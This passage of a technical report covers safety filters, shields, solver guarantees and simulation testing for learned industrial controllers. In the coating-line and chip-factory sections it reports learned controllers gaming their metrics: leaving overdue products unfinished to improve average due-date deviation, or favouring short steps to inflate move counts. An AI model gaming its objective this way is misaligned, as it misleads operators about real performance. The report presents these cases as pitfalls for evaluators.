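One exception can break the limit. If the total stands at 100 tonnes and a customer returns 5, the site may soon hold 105. But a manager can check each of these facts, which would be impossible for every order a neural network might propose. The proof also covers only the quantity on the site, so each tank still needs its own protection against overfilling, as Buncefield showed.

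Even here, guaranteeing safety in the worst case means keeping less stock than the site could usually hold. Suppose the site uses 5 tonnes a day and deliveries take six days. About 30 tonnes are always in transit, so the stock on hand can't rise above about 70 tonnes. A planner who could count on the plant using at least 3 tonnes a day could safely raise the cap by 18 tonnes. But if the plant then shut down for a week, the site would exceed its limit.

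### Safety filters

The storage proof is short because orders are only added together. A vehicle keeps rolling after braking starts and a reactor stays hot after heating stops, so a filter for such systems has to predict further ahead. The simplest design lets the learned controller act freely inside a safe set and switches to a proven backup controller at the edge of that set.

Hess and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated vehicle that is 8 metres from an obstacle and moving at 6 metres per second. A stand-in for the learned controller never brakes. The brakes can slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is 6² ÷ (2 × 5) = 3.6 metres. A state is safe if the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance. The filter does nothing until the vehicle is 3.6 metres away, then brakes as hard as possible. In practice, a learned controller may keep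 pushing the system back to the edge of the safe states, so that control switches rapidly between it and the filter.

A control barrier function makes the restriction gradual. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, for example the remaining distance minus the stopping distance. At each step, the action must satisfy

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(xₜ), with α above 0 and at most 1

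Here xₜ is the state at step t, and α is the share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(x₀), so h never becomes negative. At the storage site, h is 10, which is 100 minus the total. With α = 1 the filter allows a 10-tonne order, as in the proof above, and with α = 0.5 it allows 5 tonnes. In the survey's vehicle example, which uses a continuous version of the condition, the vehicle starts to brake about 6.6 metres from the obstacle and never needs more than about four-fifths of the available braking force.

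As in projection, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the controller's proposal. For many systems, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the harder task is finding a valid h when the actuators have limited strength. The distance to the obstacle alone is not a valid h, because a vehicle one metre away and approaching at 6 metres per second has a positive distance but can't stop in time.

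A valid filter can also stop the controller from doing its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that these filters can make a system circle endlessly or settle in the wrong place, such as in front of an obstacle it should have gone round. In their experiments with linear systems, tuning the controller and the filter together removed some of these unwanted stopping points.

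A predictive filter looks for a complete backup plan at every step. The plan begins with an action as close as possible to the controller's proposal and ends in a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe, such as standing still short of an obstacle. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one, provided the model predicted the system's movement correctly.

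The length of the plan limits what the controller may do. In the survey's example, the plan covers 30 steps of 0.05 seconds. The brakes can reduce the speed by at most 7.5 metres per second in that time, so the filter rejects any higher speed even when the obstacle is far away. A longer plan would allow higher speeds but take longer to compute. The filter must always finish before the next control step, which is hard to guarantee with nonlinear models.

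Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the controller can still avoid them, even under the worst possible disturbance. This gives the largest possible safe set, so the filter intervenes as rarely as possible. However, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 points, and one with six has a trillion. Analyzing a distillation column with hundreds of state variables is infeasible unless engineers simplify the model drastically.

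*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) defines the reachability calculation over a finite period, so a result for the next ten seconds does not guarantee safety after that. Other work combines the two methods by using the result of a reachability calculation as the barrier function, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) builds on this work. For linear systems, some methods find safe sets with less computation, and *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds the barrier condition to sets of this kind.

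Shields suit problems with discrete states and actions, such as dispatching. A program builds the shield from a finite model of the system and a formal specification, such as "no clean batch waits longer than four hours". *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes the standard construction, which considers only which outcomes are possible and ignores their probabilities. The program first discards every state that breaks the specification. It then discards every state from which no choice of actions guarantees that the system will avoid those states. The shield permits every action that keeps the system in the remaining states.

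In the furnace example, suppose the model allows one breakdown of up to two hours. The furnace might then not be free until hour 5, so the shield would delay cleaning the second batch until hour 1. If the model allowed breakdowns of any length, the shield would block all cleaning, because no clean batch would be guaranteed to start in time. Engineers must therefore state the longest breakdown they plan for, and the guarantee no longer holds if a longer one occurs.

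The computation needed to build a shield also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt and colleagues reduce it by building a separate shield for each vehicle or machine. In one example, a line of ten cars has to keep every gap above zero and below 200 metres. No car can prevent the one behind from hitting it, so each proof assumes that the car behind has a working shield. Across the two case studies, this cut the computing time from hours to seconds. Automated vehicles in a warehouse aisle could use the same argument, but a manually driven forklift in the line would violate the assumption.

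| Filter | Model it needs | Main computing cost | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | How the state responds to each action, and a valid h | Finding h in advance; a small optimisation at each step | The optimisation has no solution, so a separate backup must take over |
| Predictive filter | Predictions that stay accurate for the whole plan, and a small proven safe set | A full planning problem at each step | The filter follows the rest of its last valid plan |
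| Reachability analysis | The system's dynamics and bounds on disturbances | Exponential in the number of variables, mostly in advance | Nothing can guarantee safety in the worst case, so only a best effort remains |
| Shield | A finite list of states, actions and possible events | Exponential in the number of variables, mostly in advance | The guarantee no longer applies, and the plant needs a separate rule |

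The last column matters only if the model is wrong or the system starts outside the safe set, for example after an unexpectedly large disturbance or a sensor fault. The storage site can then always order nothing, and a slow warehouse vehicle can usually stop, but a chemical reactor may have no such option. At Synthron, the last opportunity to prevent the runaway with the existing equipment probably came before the workers added the monomer, so a filter on the cooling valve alone would have acted too late.

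### What a solver proves when a model makes some of the choices

A proof can also show that no better schedule exists. A constraint-programming solver builds schedules one choice at a time. It keeps the best schedule found so far and stops exploring a set of choices once it can show that they can't lead to a better one. When it has explored or ruled out every possibility, it has proved that its best schedule is optimal.

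Learning can speed up this search without weakening the proof. In *Enhancing Constraint Programming via Supervised Learning for Job Shop Scheduling*, Sun, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained models on the optimal schedules of 100 small problems, each with nine jobs and nine machines. For a new problem, the model predicts a good schedule, and the solver uses the prediction to decide which choices to try first. A bad prediction slows the search, but the solver still examines or rules out every alternative.

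On problems with 14 jobs and 14 machines, the solver with its default order needed an average of about 37,100 search branches to find the shortest schedule and prove it was the shortest. The best learned order cut this to about 19,200. An earlier learning method did almost as well, at 19,800, but took 14 hours to train, compared with a few seconds for the newer one. An order based on the true optimal schedule, as if the prediction had been perfect, averaged 48,800 branches at this size, with enormous variation between problems. This order gives the solver the best schedule at the start, but the solver must still prove that no other schedule is shorter, and the order does not always shorten that proof.

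Liu and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers less once the learned model fixes a choice that the solver can't undo. Suppose two jobs each take four hours on machine A or five hours on machine B. If the model assigns both to A, the solver can correctly prove that eight hours is the shortest schedule with that assignment, but the work would take only five hours with one job on each machine.

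Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling*, accept this loss in exchange for speed. Their software schedules a limited window of operations, carries out the first part, then plans a new window that overlaps the old one. A neural network predicts which operations in the overlap should stay on the same machine and fixes them there. The solver chooses machines for the other operations and start times for all of them, within a time limit.

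In problems with 1,600 operations on 40 machines, fixing operations in this way cut the solving time by 47% compared with planning each window afresh. The total delay in starting operations fell by 13%, probably because the solver could search the smaller problem more thoroughly in the time allowed. A crude rule that fixed the first 40% of the overlap cut the solving time by 35%, but raised the delay to almost four times the original. The solver could prove its schedule for one window optimal under either rule, so such a proof does not show whether the fixed operations were well chosen.

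For large problems, insisting on a complete proof can produce much worse schedules. Li and colleagues also gave the solver whole problems with 2,000 operations. After ten hours, its schedules averaged 18,821 time units, compared with 4,982 for the learned method in under eight minutes. Most of that improvement came from splitting the problem into windows, since the same windows without learning gave 5,207 in about 14 minutes. The solver could in principle have proved a schedule optimal, but a planner who had to release one that day would have been better off using either windowed method, even without that guarantee.

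A planner can recover part of the guarantee by calculating a lower bound, a time that no schedule for the whole problem can beat. In the example with two jobs, each job takes at least four hours, so an eight-hour schedule is at most twice as long as the best one. The bound is valid whatever the network fixed, although a loose bound is of little use.

An optimality proof also holds only for the processing times in the model. If a job takes six hours instead of the modeled four, a different schedule may have been better. Liu and colleagues describe a study of power-plant scheduling that reports how close the solver came to the best plan for a fixed list of scenarios, and separately estimates the plan's cost by random simulation.

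### Guarantees with a stated probability

Many quantities in a factory have no firm upper limit. Engineers can't prove that a lot will never wait longer than three hours, but they may be able to prove that a forecast will be right 95% of the time. Conformal prediction is widely used for this and works with any forecasting model.

Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded errors of a waiting-time forecast, from lots not used to build it. Sorted from smallest to largest, the 95th error is 40 minutes. If the next lot comes from the same process, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places once it is added to the list, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 40 minutes. Adding 40 minutes to each forecast therefore gives an upper limit that holds at least 95% of the time. In general, with n recorded errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the margin to add is the error in position (n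 + 1)(1 − δ), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

This proof makes no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the forecast, but a poor forecast needs a large margin. Strict guarantees need a lot of data. To guarantee a failure rate of 0.1%, for example, the engineer needs at least 999 recorded errors.

The 95% is an average over all lots. If a rare recipe accounts for 5% of lots, its limit could fail 43% of the time while the others fail 3%, and the overall failure rate would still be 5%. An engineer who cares about that recipe has to calculate a separate margin for it from its own much shorter record.

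The central assumption is that new lots resemble the recorded ones, so that their order makes no difference. A new recipe or a worn machine breaks this assumption. The controller can break it too, because a dispatcher that acts on the forecasts changes the queues being forecast. If the dispatcher compares 20 lots and picks the one with the shortest predicted wait, it will also tend to pick lots whose waits the forecast underestimates, so the 95% rate, which applies to a lot picked at random, may not hold. Some versions of the method widen the margin after each failure. This can restore the average rate over a long period, but it doesn't guarantee that the margin will cover the next lot's wait.

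Other statistical methods assume more. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees available for each family of learning methods. A Gaussian process, for example, learns how a system moves and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The limits it gives for its prediction errors hold with a stated probability if the engineers have correctly described the noise and the likely shape of the system. A related method that fits an equation of a fixed form can be overconfident if the form is wrong. The paper lists the guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the system as "none intrinsic", so a controller trained this way needs an external filter before anyone can prove much about it.

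### Proofs about models and events in plants

These proofs apply to models of a plant, so a critic might object that they give false comfort because they don't cover faults such as worn brakes and stuck gauges. In the vehicle example, suppose worn brakes slow the vehicle by only 4 metres per second every second instead of 5. The switching filter still waits until the vehicle is 3.6 metres from the obstacle before braking, and the vehicle hits it at about 2.7 metres per second. The proof contains no error, but it assumes a braking rate that the worn brakes can't reach.

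Measurements can fail as well. Hess and colleagues' analysis assumes that the filter has exact information about the state. A filter at Buncefield that relied on the stuck level gauge would have calculated that the tank still had room and let the petrol flow. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds shields for systems that reveal only part of their state, but says that shielding needs to scale better. Hess and colleagues accept the objection in general terms. They call it an "idealization" that a filter can cut the probability of reaching an uncontrollable state to zero, and conclude that in practice a filter can only reduce that probability.

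Engineers can build the likely errors into the proof. A filter that assumes worn brakes starts to brake at 4.5 metres and stops in time. At the storage site, if the true total may exceed the recorded one by up to 4 tonnes, the cap falls from 10 tonnes to 6, and the same induction works. The margin must also cover errors that build up. If each delivery contains half a tonne more than recorded, eight deliveries use up the 4 tonnes, so the site needs regular stock counts. Gradual filters already have some margin. The barrier filter in the vehicle example would still stop the vehicle just in time with worn brakes, because it begins to brake much earlier.

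Another response is to test the model during operation. Software predicts the next measurement, compares it with the real one, and hands control to the fallback if the difference exceeds the error that the proof allows for. Comparing the flow into the Buncefield tank with the unchanging level reading could have exposed the stuck gauge long before the overflow. But this check only finds faults that affect the data. Worn brakes don't affect the data until they are used, and by then a vehicle under the switching filter is already too close to stop. The operator therefore has to test the brakes regularly, just as chemical plants test their emergency valves.

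The objection therefore reduces the value of a proof but doesn't eliminate it. A filter lets a firm rely on a list of facts about brakes, gauges and stock records, which engineers have long experience in checking, instead of trusting the network in every situation it may meet. This argument is strongest for simple limits such as the storage cap, where a manager can read the whole list in a minute. It is much weaker for a distillation column, whose model contains many uncertain quantities and whose instruments measure only part of the state.

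### The cost of safety margins

Each margin reduces capacity. The weaker-brake assumption adds 0.9 metres (25%) to the 3.6-metre stopping distance. The barrier filter starts to slow the vehicle 3 metres earlier than the switching filter does. The error allowance at the storage site takes 4% of the permitted quantity. These losses come from uncertainty and add to the loss from the limit itself, which was already large in the Amazon tote experiment.

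There are few measurements from industrial tasks. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project the German research institute carried out for Hitachi. In simulation, a learned controller used a robot arm to move a workpiece while a person entered the workspace. Across 10,000 scenarios, each protective measure increased the share that ended safely, and all the measures together did better than any one alone. In some scenarios, the measures stopped the arm when it would have finished the task safely. The institute calls the loss of productivity acceptable but gives no figures, so other firms can't judge whether it would be acceptable to them.

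Like action masks, shields can make training more effective. Brorholt and colleagues found that training with shields produced considerably better policies for the same amount of training. After training, a shield may still reduce performance by blocking a profitable action because of an event that almost never happens.

The proof itself also takes work. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing but say that nobody has yet shown by how much. They warn that certifying the safe set for a complicated system with an uncertain model could take about as much effort as validating the controller directly.

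## What simulation experiments show

Developers usually run a learned controller in a simulated plant to estimate how much sooner orders will finish and how often the controller will breach limits that haven't been proved to hold. A proof can establish that a limit always holds in a model of the plant, but it doesn't provide either estimate. Four recent experiments modelled chip factories, a coating line and a compressed-air system. All four drew on real plants, but none ran the learned controller on the real equipment, so all their gains are simulated.

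### How a factory simulator works

A discrete-event simulator keeps a list of future events, such as the arrival of a lot or the end of a furnace run, each with its time. It jumps to the earliest event, updates the state of the factory, adds any resulting events to the list, and repeats. Suppose a furnace becomes free at 8:00. The simulator gives the controller the list of waiting lots, and the controller picks a batch. The simulator then draws a processing time at random, say three hours, and schedules the end of the run for 11:00. If a breakdown at 9:30 takes 75 minutes to repair, the simulator moves the end of the run to 12:15.

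When several events happen at the same moment, their order can change the result. The simulator built by Hoss and colleagues always processes breakdowns first, and deliveries before machine starts, so a machine can start a job that has just arrived.

The simulator needs data from the plant. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator modelled on a factory of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Its data cover the equipment, the operations each machine is qualified to perform, processing times, and the position of every lot at a given moment. Engineers also have to describe how often machines fail and for how long, not just their average downtime. One eight-hour breakdown a week stops a machine for as long as eight one-hour breakdowns, but is far more likely to make a cleaned batch miss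 a four-hour limit.

A number called the random seed determines which breakdowns and processing times occur in a run. By reusing the seed, developers can test the learned controller and the existing rule on the same breakdowns. They usually discard data from the start of each run, before the simulated factory has settled. Yeganeh and colleagues let a random policy run the factory for 20 shifts and then measured the next 90. They had 31 scenarios from about one month of production. They trained on 21 and kept ten for testing, as far in time from the training scenarios as possible.

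### Two studies of chip factories

Stöckermann and colleagues found 23 earlier studies of learned dispatching in chip factories. Of the 21 that reported machine counts, 19 used models with 220 machines or fewer. A real factory can have over a thousand. One exception was a 2023 study by Tassel and others, whose scheduler used an evolution strategy on SMT2020, a public model of a large factory. The Infineon team ran two learning methods on three models in the same simulator, which removed one common obstacle to comparing results.

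| Model | Machines | Products | Rule to beat | Best gains from the evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minifab | 5 | 3 | Least processing time remaining | Over 10% in tardiness, under 10% in throughput |
| SMT2020 | Over 1,000 | 10 | Least time to due date relative to work remaining | Over 10% in tardiness, under 10% in throughput |
| Industry data | Over 1,000 | Over 100 | Rules tuned by experts for each group of machines | Up to 4% in tardiness, up to 1% in throughput |

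The other method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that updates the network many times during a run. PPO achieved significant gains only on the five-machine model. Stöckermann and colleagues suspect that in a large factory the reward is too noisy and comes too late. They recalculated the reward once an hour from the previous 24 hours of production, so good and bad decisions within the same hour earned the same reward. The effects of those decisions could also appear weeks later. The evolution strategy avoids these problems because it scores only the run as a whole.

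Forty rounds of training took hours on the small model and days on the larger SMT2020 model, and 200 rounds gave better results than 40. Gains grew as the learned controller ran a larger share of the machines. On the small model, controlling only the furnaces achieved little, because a furnace can fill its batches well only if earlier machines send it suitable lots.

The gains shrank in unfamiliar conditions. On the industry data, the team trained a policy on two product mixes and tested it on those and others. The policy kept part of its advantage, but on each measure it did slightly worse than the existing rules for at least one mix. The "up to 4%" figure is therefore a best case. Even a 1% gain can be worth having, since a chip factory costs millions of dollars a week to run.

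Yeganeh and colleagues dealt with the delayed reward differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the state at the next decision as the result of the last one. In a factory the next decision usually concerns another machine, and the first lot is still in process. Their method groups all the decisions from a six-hour period, often thousands, and trains the network to make this error small:

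error = (average of [Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − R)²

Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run value of choosing lot a in state s, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state when that lot's step ends. R is the change in factory-wide output and machine use over the six hours. The network therefore has to learn these values from factory-wide results that many overlapping decisions produce together.

In the ten test scenarios, each with three starting conditions, the best learned controller raised throughput by 20.7% over "first in, first out". Choosing lots at random lowered it by 21.2%. The rule "shortest next operation first", which involves no learning, raised it by 13.9%, so the learned controller's throughput was about 6% higher than that rule's (120.7 ÷ 113.9 = 1.06).

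Another version learned only from about seven million recorded decisions by a random policy and gained 18.0%. With the same data, a standard method that adds up rewards over several successive decisions did 3.4% worse than "first in, first out". But a simpler method that treats each decision as independent gained 16.2%, and the margins of error were about five percentage points, so the evidence that grouping works better is weak. The recorded decisions came from the simulator, so it is still unknown whether a factory's own records would work as well.

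The study also doesn't show how well the controllers meet due dates, which were not part of the objective. The reward counted wafer moves from one step to the next, and a controller can increase that count by favouring short steps, even if few wafers leave the factory. Under the best controller, one of seven sections of the process had 91% more lots on average than under "first in, first out". Before using such a controller, a factory would need to know whether any of those lots exceeded their maximum waits.

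### A coating line and a compressed-air system

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario*, Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues (2026) modelled a line that gives products a protective coat and then a coloured powder coat. Changing colour means cleaning the powder cabin, and some changes take longer than others. When a cabin is free, the controller picks one of four colours or waits. The team trained one controller with PPO and another with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the long-run value of each choice. They tested each controller at loads from about 75% to 140% of capacity, with 100 runs per load. The table gives averages over all loads, with times in the simulator's own units.

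| Method | Set-up time per product | Deviation from due date | Unfinished products |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.7 | 1,144 | 54 |
| DQN | 43.0 | 940 | 145 |
| Least set-up time first, once five products are waiting | 50.2 | 1,112 | 61 |
| Least set-up time first | 67.1 | 1,210 | 57 |
| Earliest due date first | 83.2 | 1,489 | 73 |

PPO gave the best overall result. DQN came closest to the due dates on average but finished the fewest products, leaving almost three times as many unfinished as PPO. Unfinished products have no completion time, so a controller can improve its average deviation from the due dates by leaving its most overdue products unfinished.

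The rules in this comparison also ran without a human supervisor. Kröger and colleagues point out that if the station for finishing blue products fails, a supervisor will stop the powder cabins from coating more of them, while a simple rule may carry on until it runs out. PPO should therefore be compared with a rule assisted by a supervisor, which they plan to test later. Their model also leaves out transport times and worker availability.

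Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, examined, in several layers, a controller that sets the output of three 30 kW compressors in a tool factory's air supply. The simulator's parameters come from two weeks of measurements taken every five seconds. It updates the tank pressure from the difference between the air supplied and the air used. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity and penalties for pressure above a reference value and for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often.

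The first layer is a perturbation test, in which engineers feed the policy invented inputs and check whether its response makes physical sense. The team held the pressure at each of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, three of them above the system's 8-bar limit, and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At the lower pressures, output rose with demand and jumped when another compressor started.

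Sensitivity analysis, the second layer, measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Across 800 random states, pressure had the most influence in every set-up. The third layer, SHAP, is a form of feature attribution that divides the difference between one decision and an average decision among the inputs. The two methods mostly agreed, but in one set-up SHAP gave the current level of one compressor 28% of the weight it gave pressure, while sensitivity analysis gave it only 8%.

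These checks can reveal a controller that has learned the wrong thing. After only five rounds of training, SHAP ranked one compressor's own level as more important than the pressure, which makes little physical sense. The checks on low pressure are particularly useful because low pressure would stop the tools, yet the published reward has no term for it. SHAP showed that the trained policy did push for more output at minimum pressure, but a controller can respond to the right input and still respond too late. The controller's pressure limit is only a penalty in the reward, so protection against a burst tank has to come from separate equipment such as a relief valve.

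Finally, the team tested the controller in simulation on the factory's recorded demand. On one representative day, it kept the pressure below 8 bar and used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, which is a stronger baseline than a textbook rule. But the day came from the same dataset used to set the simulator's parameters, and the learned controller's pressure was calculated. If its energy use was also calculated, from fitted power curves, while the installed controller's was metered, an error of a few per cent in the curves could account for the whole saving. Bezold and colleagues leave tests over more days to future work.

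### Weak comparisons

A learned controller can improve greatly on a poor rule and still perform worse than a good one. On Minifab, "first in, first out" produced 100 units of tardiness and the best simple rule produced 61.5. A controller that cut the first figure by 30% would still produce 70 units, more than the best simple rule, which needs no training. On SMT2020, "shortest next operation first" produced about 42 times the tardiness of the best rule, so a controller could remove 90% of it and still produce about four times as much as the best rule.

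"Shortest next operation first" did well in the STMicroelectronics model, but on SMT2020 it completed 21% fewer wafers than "first in, first out". Part of the difference may come from what each study counted as output. Either way, a firm should test several rules in its own simulator and tune the best of them before crediting the learned controller with a gain. Hoss and colleagues compared their learned controller with only two rules, while *SLAB*, the scheduler for module factories, was compared with eight, including four that account for the waits between operations.

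Comparisons with solvers need similar care. Hoss and colleagues left out exact solvers because they considered them impractical for large problems. *SLAB* includes such a comparison, and the better method depended on the size of the order. The learned controller's schedules were 4.0% longer than those a solver found in 300 seconds for orders of 10 modules, and 0.7% longer for orders of 20. For orders of 50 and 80 modules, they were 6.6% and 7.6% shorter than the solver's, even though the solver had 600 seconds and started from a simple rule's schedule. The learned controller needed 13 seconds for 80 modules.

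These figures support using the solver for small orders and the learned controller for large ones. No controller can beat the optimum, but it can beat the schedule from a solver that runs out of time. That schedule depends on the time limit, the computer and the starting schedule, so a fair report states all three, along with the solver's lower bound. It should also count all the time each method needs. Liu and colleagues warn that the time a network takes to produce an answer excludes the decoding, repair and checking that follow. They found no evidence for ranking learning against optimisation on equal terms.

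Another weakness is testing controllers in the same conditions used to train them. Kröger and colleagues trained and tested their controllers on the same range of loads. This is a reasonable test of normal operation, but it shows little about how the controllers would handle a load or colour mix outside that range. *SLAB* used a more demanding test, training on orders of 10 modules and testing on orders up to eight times as large.

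A test can also overstate a controller's performance if developers use it to choose between versions. In Yeganeh and colleagues' experiments, training error did not reliably predict performance. One version with an error of 4.7 gained 12.6% in throughput, while a later one with an error of 5.8 gained 17.9%. Developers therefore need simulated trials to choose a version. The best score in those trials is partly luck, so they need fresh scenarios to measure the chosen version's real performance.

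Averages can hide rare breaches even in a fair comparison. Suppose that in 1% of runs a controller enters a state that doubles the number of unfinished products. The average rises by only 1%, which is easily lost in normal variation. With 100 runs, there is also a 37% chance that the failure never appears (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). Studies should therefore report the worst run and the number of breaches of each limit alongside the average.

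### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a controller completes n independent simulated shifts without a breach. If its true breach rate is p per shift, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 simulated shifts without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 3 in 10,000 shifts. Those 10,000 shifts represent nine years of production at three shifts a day, but the result is still compatible with a breach every three years at one plant, or about every eight weeks across a company with 20 such plants. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million shifts without a breach. A single breach in 10,000 shifts would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

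The formula assumes that shifts are independent, but successive shifts in one run are not, because a queue from Monday is still there on Tuesday. Yeganeh and colleagues' test covered 30 runs of 90 shifts, or 2,700 shifts. If somebody had counted breaches and found none, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.1% per shift. But the 30 runs used only ten scenarios. If breaches depend mainly on the scenario, such as the mix of products, the test contains only ten independent trials. The upper bound from the exact formula is then 26% of such scenarios containing a breach.

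A bound of 3 in 10,000 shifts may be more than good enough for a limit on late orders, but it would be far too high for an explosion. A dispatching simulator can't establish even that bound for explosions, because it normally doesn't model fires or gas releases. Simulations without a breach are evidence only about breaches that the simulator can represent, under the conditions it simulates.

### Stress tests and rare-event search

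A stress test deliberately puts the controller into difficult conditions. For the furnace dispatcher, an engineer might simulate a breakdown just after two batches have left cleaning, or add an urgent lot when every queue is full. Testing these situations takes a few runs, whereas random simulation might have to cover years of production to reach them.

*SLAB* tests six kinds of disruption on orders of 50 modules. After five of them, replanning with the learned controller gave the shortest schedules on average. After the other, a short station breakdown, a solver given 30 seconds did better. When the waits between operations varied at random, replanning kept schedules within 0.32% of their length under known waits. A factory can use such results to decide when to use a fallback. They don't show how often each disruption will happen, and engineers can test only the disruptions they have thought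 of.

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare breach. The simulator makes the dangerous events more common and then corrects for this. Suppose each of two furnaces has a 1% chance of failing in a shift, independently of the other. Both fail in about one shift in 10,000, so an ordinary test of that length may contain no example. If the engineer raises each chance to 20%, both fail in about 400 of 10,000 shifts. Each of these shifts then counts as only (0.01 ÷ 0.20)² = 0.0025 of a shift. If 100 of them end in a breach, the estimated rate from this cause is

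100 × 0.0025 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000025

or one shift in 40,000. Ordinary simulation would need about four million shifts to produce 100 such breaches.

The correction is accurate only if the probabilities used in it are accurate. If both furnaces share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 shifts, they stop together at about 11 times the rate used in the calculation. The estimated breach rate could then be too low by a similar factor, even though the simulation ran correctly.

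A search program goes beyond a fixed list of stress tests by varying the timing of breakdowns, arrivals and delays to find the combination that brings the controller closest to a breach. It uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, so it can find combinations that no engineer would have suggested. Developers can replay any breach it finds, correct the mask or the policy, and keep the case for testing later versions. A search that finds no breach is weaker evidence, because it may have missed one unless it covered every possibility. The 3 ÷ n bound doesn't apply to these searches because their runs are neither random nor independent.

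Bezold and colleagues say that rare and adversarial scenarios need more research before anyone can fully endorse such controllers for safety-critical use. Faster search alone will not be enough, because it can only combine events that the simulator contains. For example, a simulator that always gives the controller the true level in a tank cannot reproduce a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield.

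## Why results from a simulator often fail in the plant

A policy that does well in a simulator can fail in the plant because the plant behaves differently, or because the controller lacks data that the simulator supplied. The resulting difference in performance is called the simulation-to-plant gap. A simulator stores the exact value of everything it models, so developers can give the policy the exact level in a tank or the true wear of a tool. A real plant measures only some of these values, and some measurements are late or wrong.

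### Acting on incomplete data

A Markov decision process assumes that the controller knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption. The controller receives only an observation o, such as a gauge reading, and several different states could have produced it. A controller that makes full use of its data therefore keeps a belief b, which gives each possible state s a probability. After each action a and observation o, it updates the belief:

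b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a moves the plant from state s to s′, and O(o | s′) is the probability of observation o if the plant is in s′. The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

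Suppose a cutting machine has no wear sensor and its tool is either sharp or worn. Each batch has a 10% chance of wearing out a sharp tool, and a worn tool stays worn until somebody replaces it. With a sharp tool, 5% of batches come out rough, and with a worn one, 40% do. The controller initially assigns a 20% probability to the tool being worn. It runs a batch, which comes out rough.

| Tool after the batch | Prediction | Chance of a rough batch | Product | New belief |
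|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Worn | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.112 | 76% |

A smooth batch would have left the estimated probability that the tool was worn at about 20%. A second rough batch in a row would raise it to 97%.

A policy trained on complete states needs the tool's condition, "sharp" or "worn", as an input, and the plant can't supply it. If engineers set the input permanently to "sharp", the policy will never trigger a tool change. Training also teaches the policy to skip inspections, because an inspection in the simulator takes time and reveals nothing that the policy doesn't already have. In the plant, finding out whether the tool is worn may be worth more than producing another batch.

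The belief is accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate it are accurate. If worn tools produce rough batches 10% of the time instead of 40%, the correct belief after one rough batch is 44%, not 76%. Exact updates are also practical only for small problems. Ten such machines have 1,024 combinations of sharp and worn tools, and a distillation column has hundreds of variables that can take any value in a range.

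### What the data leave out

| Missing fact | What the controller receives | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of the feed between laboratory tests | The last result, perhaps hours old | Keeping valve settings that suited the old feed |
| Sensor error | A reading that is stuck or too high | Correcting a deviation that doesn't exist, or missing a real one |
| Condition of a tool | Only whether the machine is running | Sending a delicate job to a worn tool |
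| A hold that nobody has recorded | A lot that appears ready | Choosing a lot that can't start, while the machine stands idle |
| Recent events that the system records late | The plant as it was some minutes ago | Sending a lot to a machine that has just failed |
| Operators' informal workarounds | The official procedure | Planning work for a machine that operators avoid |

A learned controller can receive distorted data even when every sensor works properly. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned heating controller that ran for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller used the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, but it acted through a thermostat with its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often reached its setting and stopped the heating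 early. The house therefore used less energy than the controller had predicted, which distorted the data the controller was still learning from.

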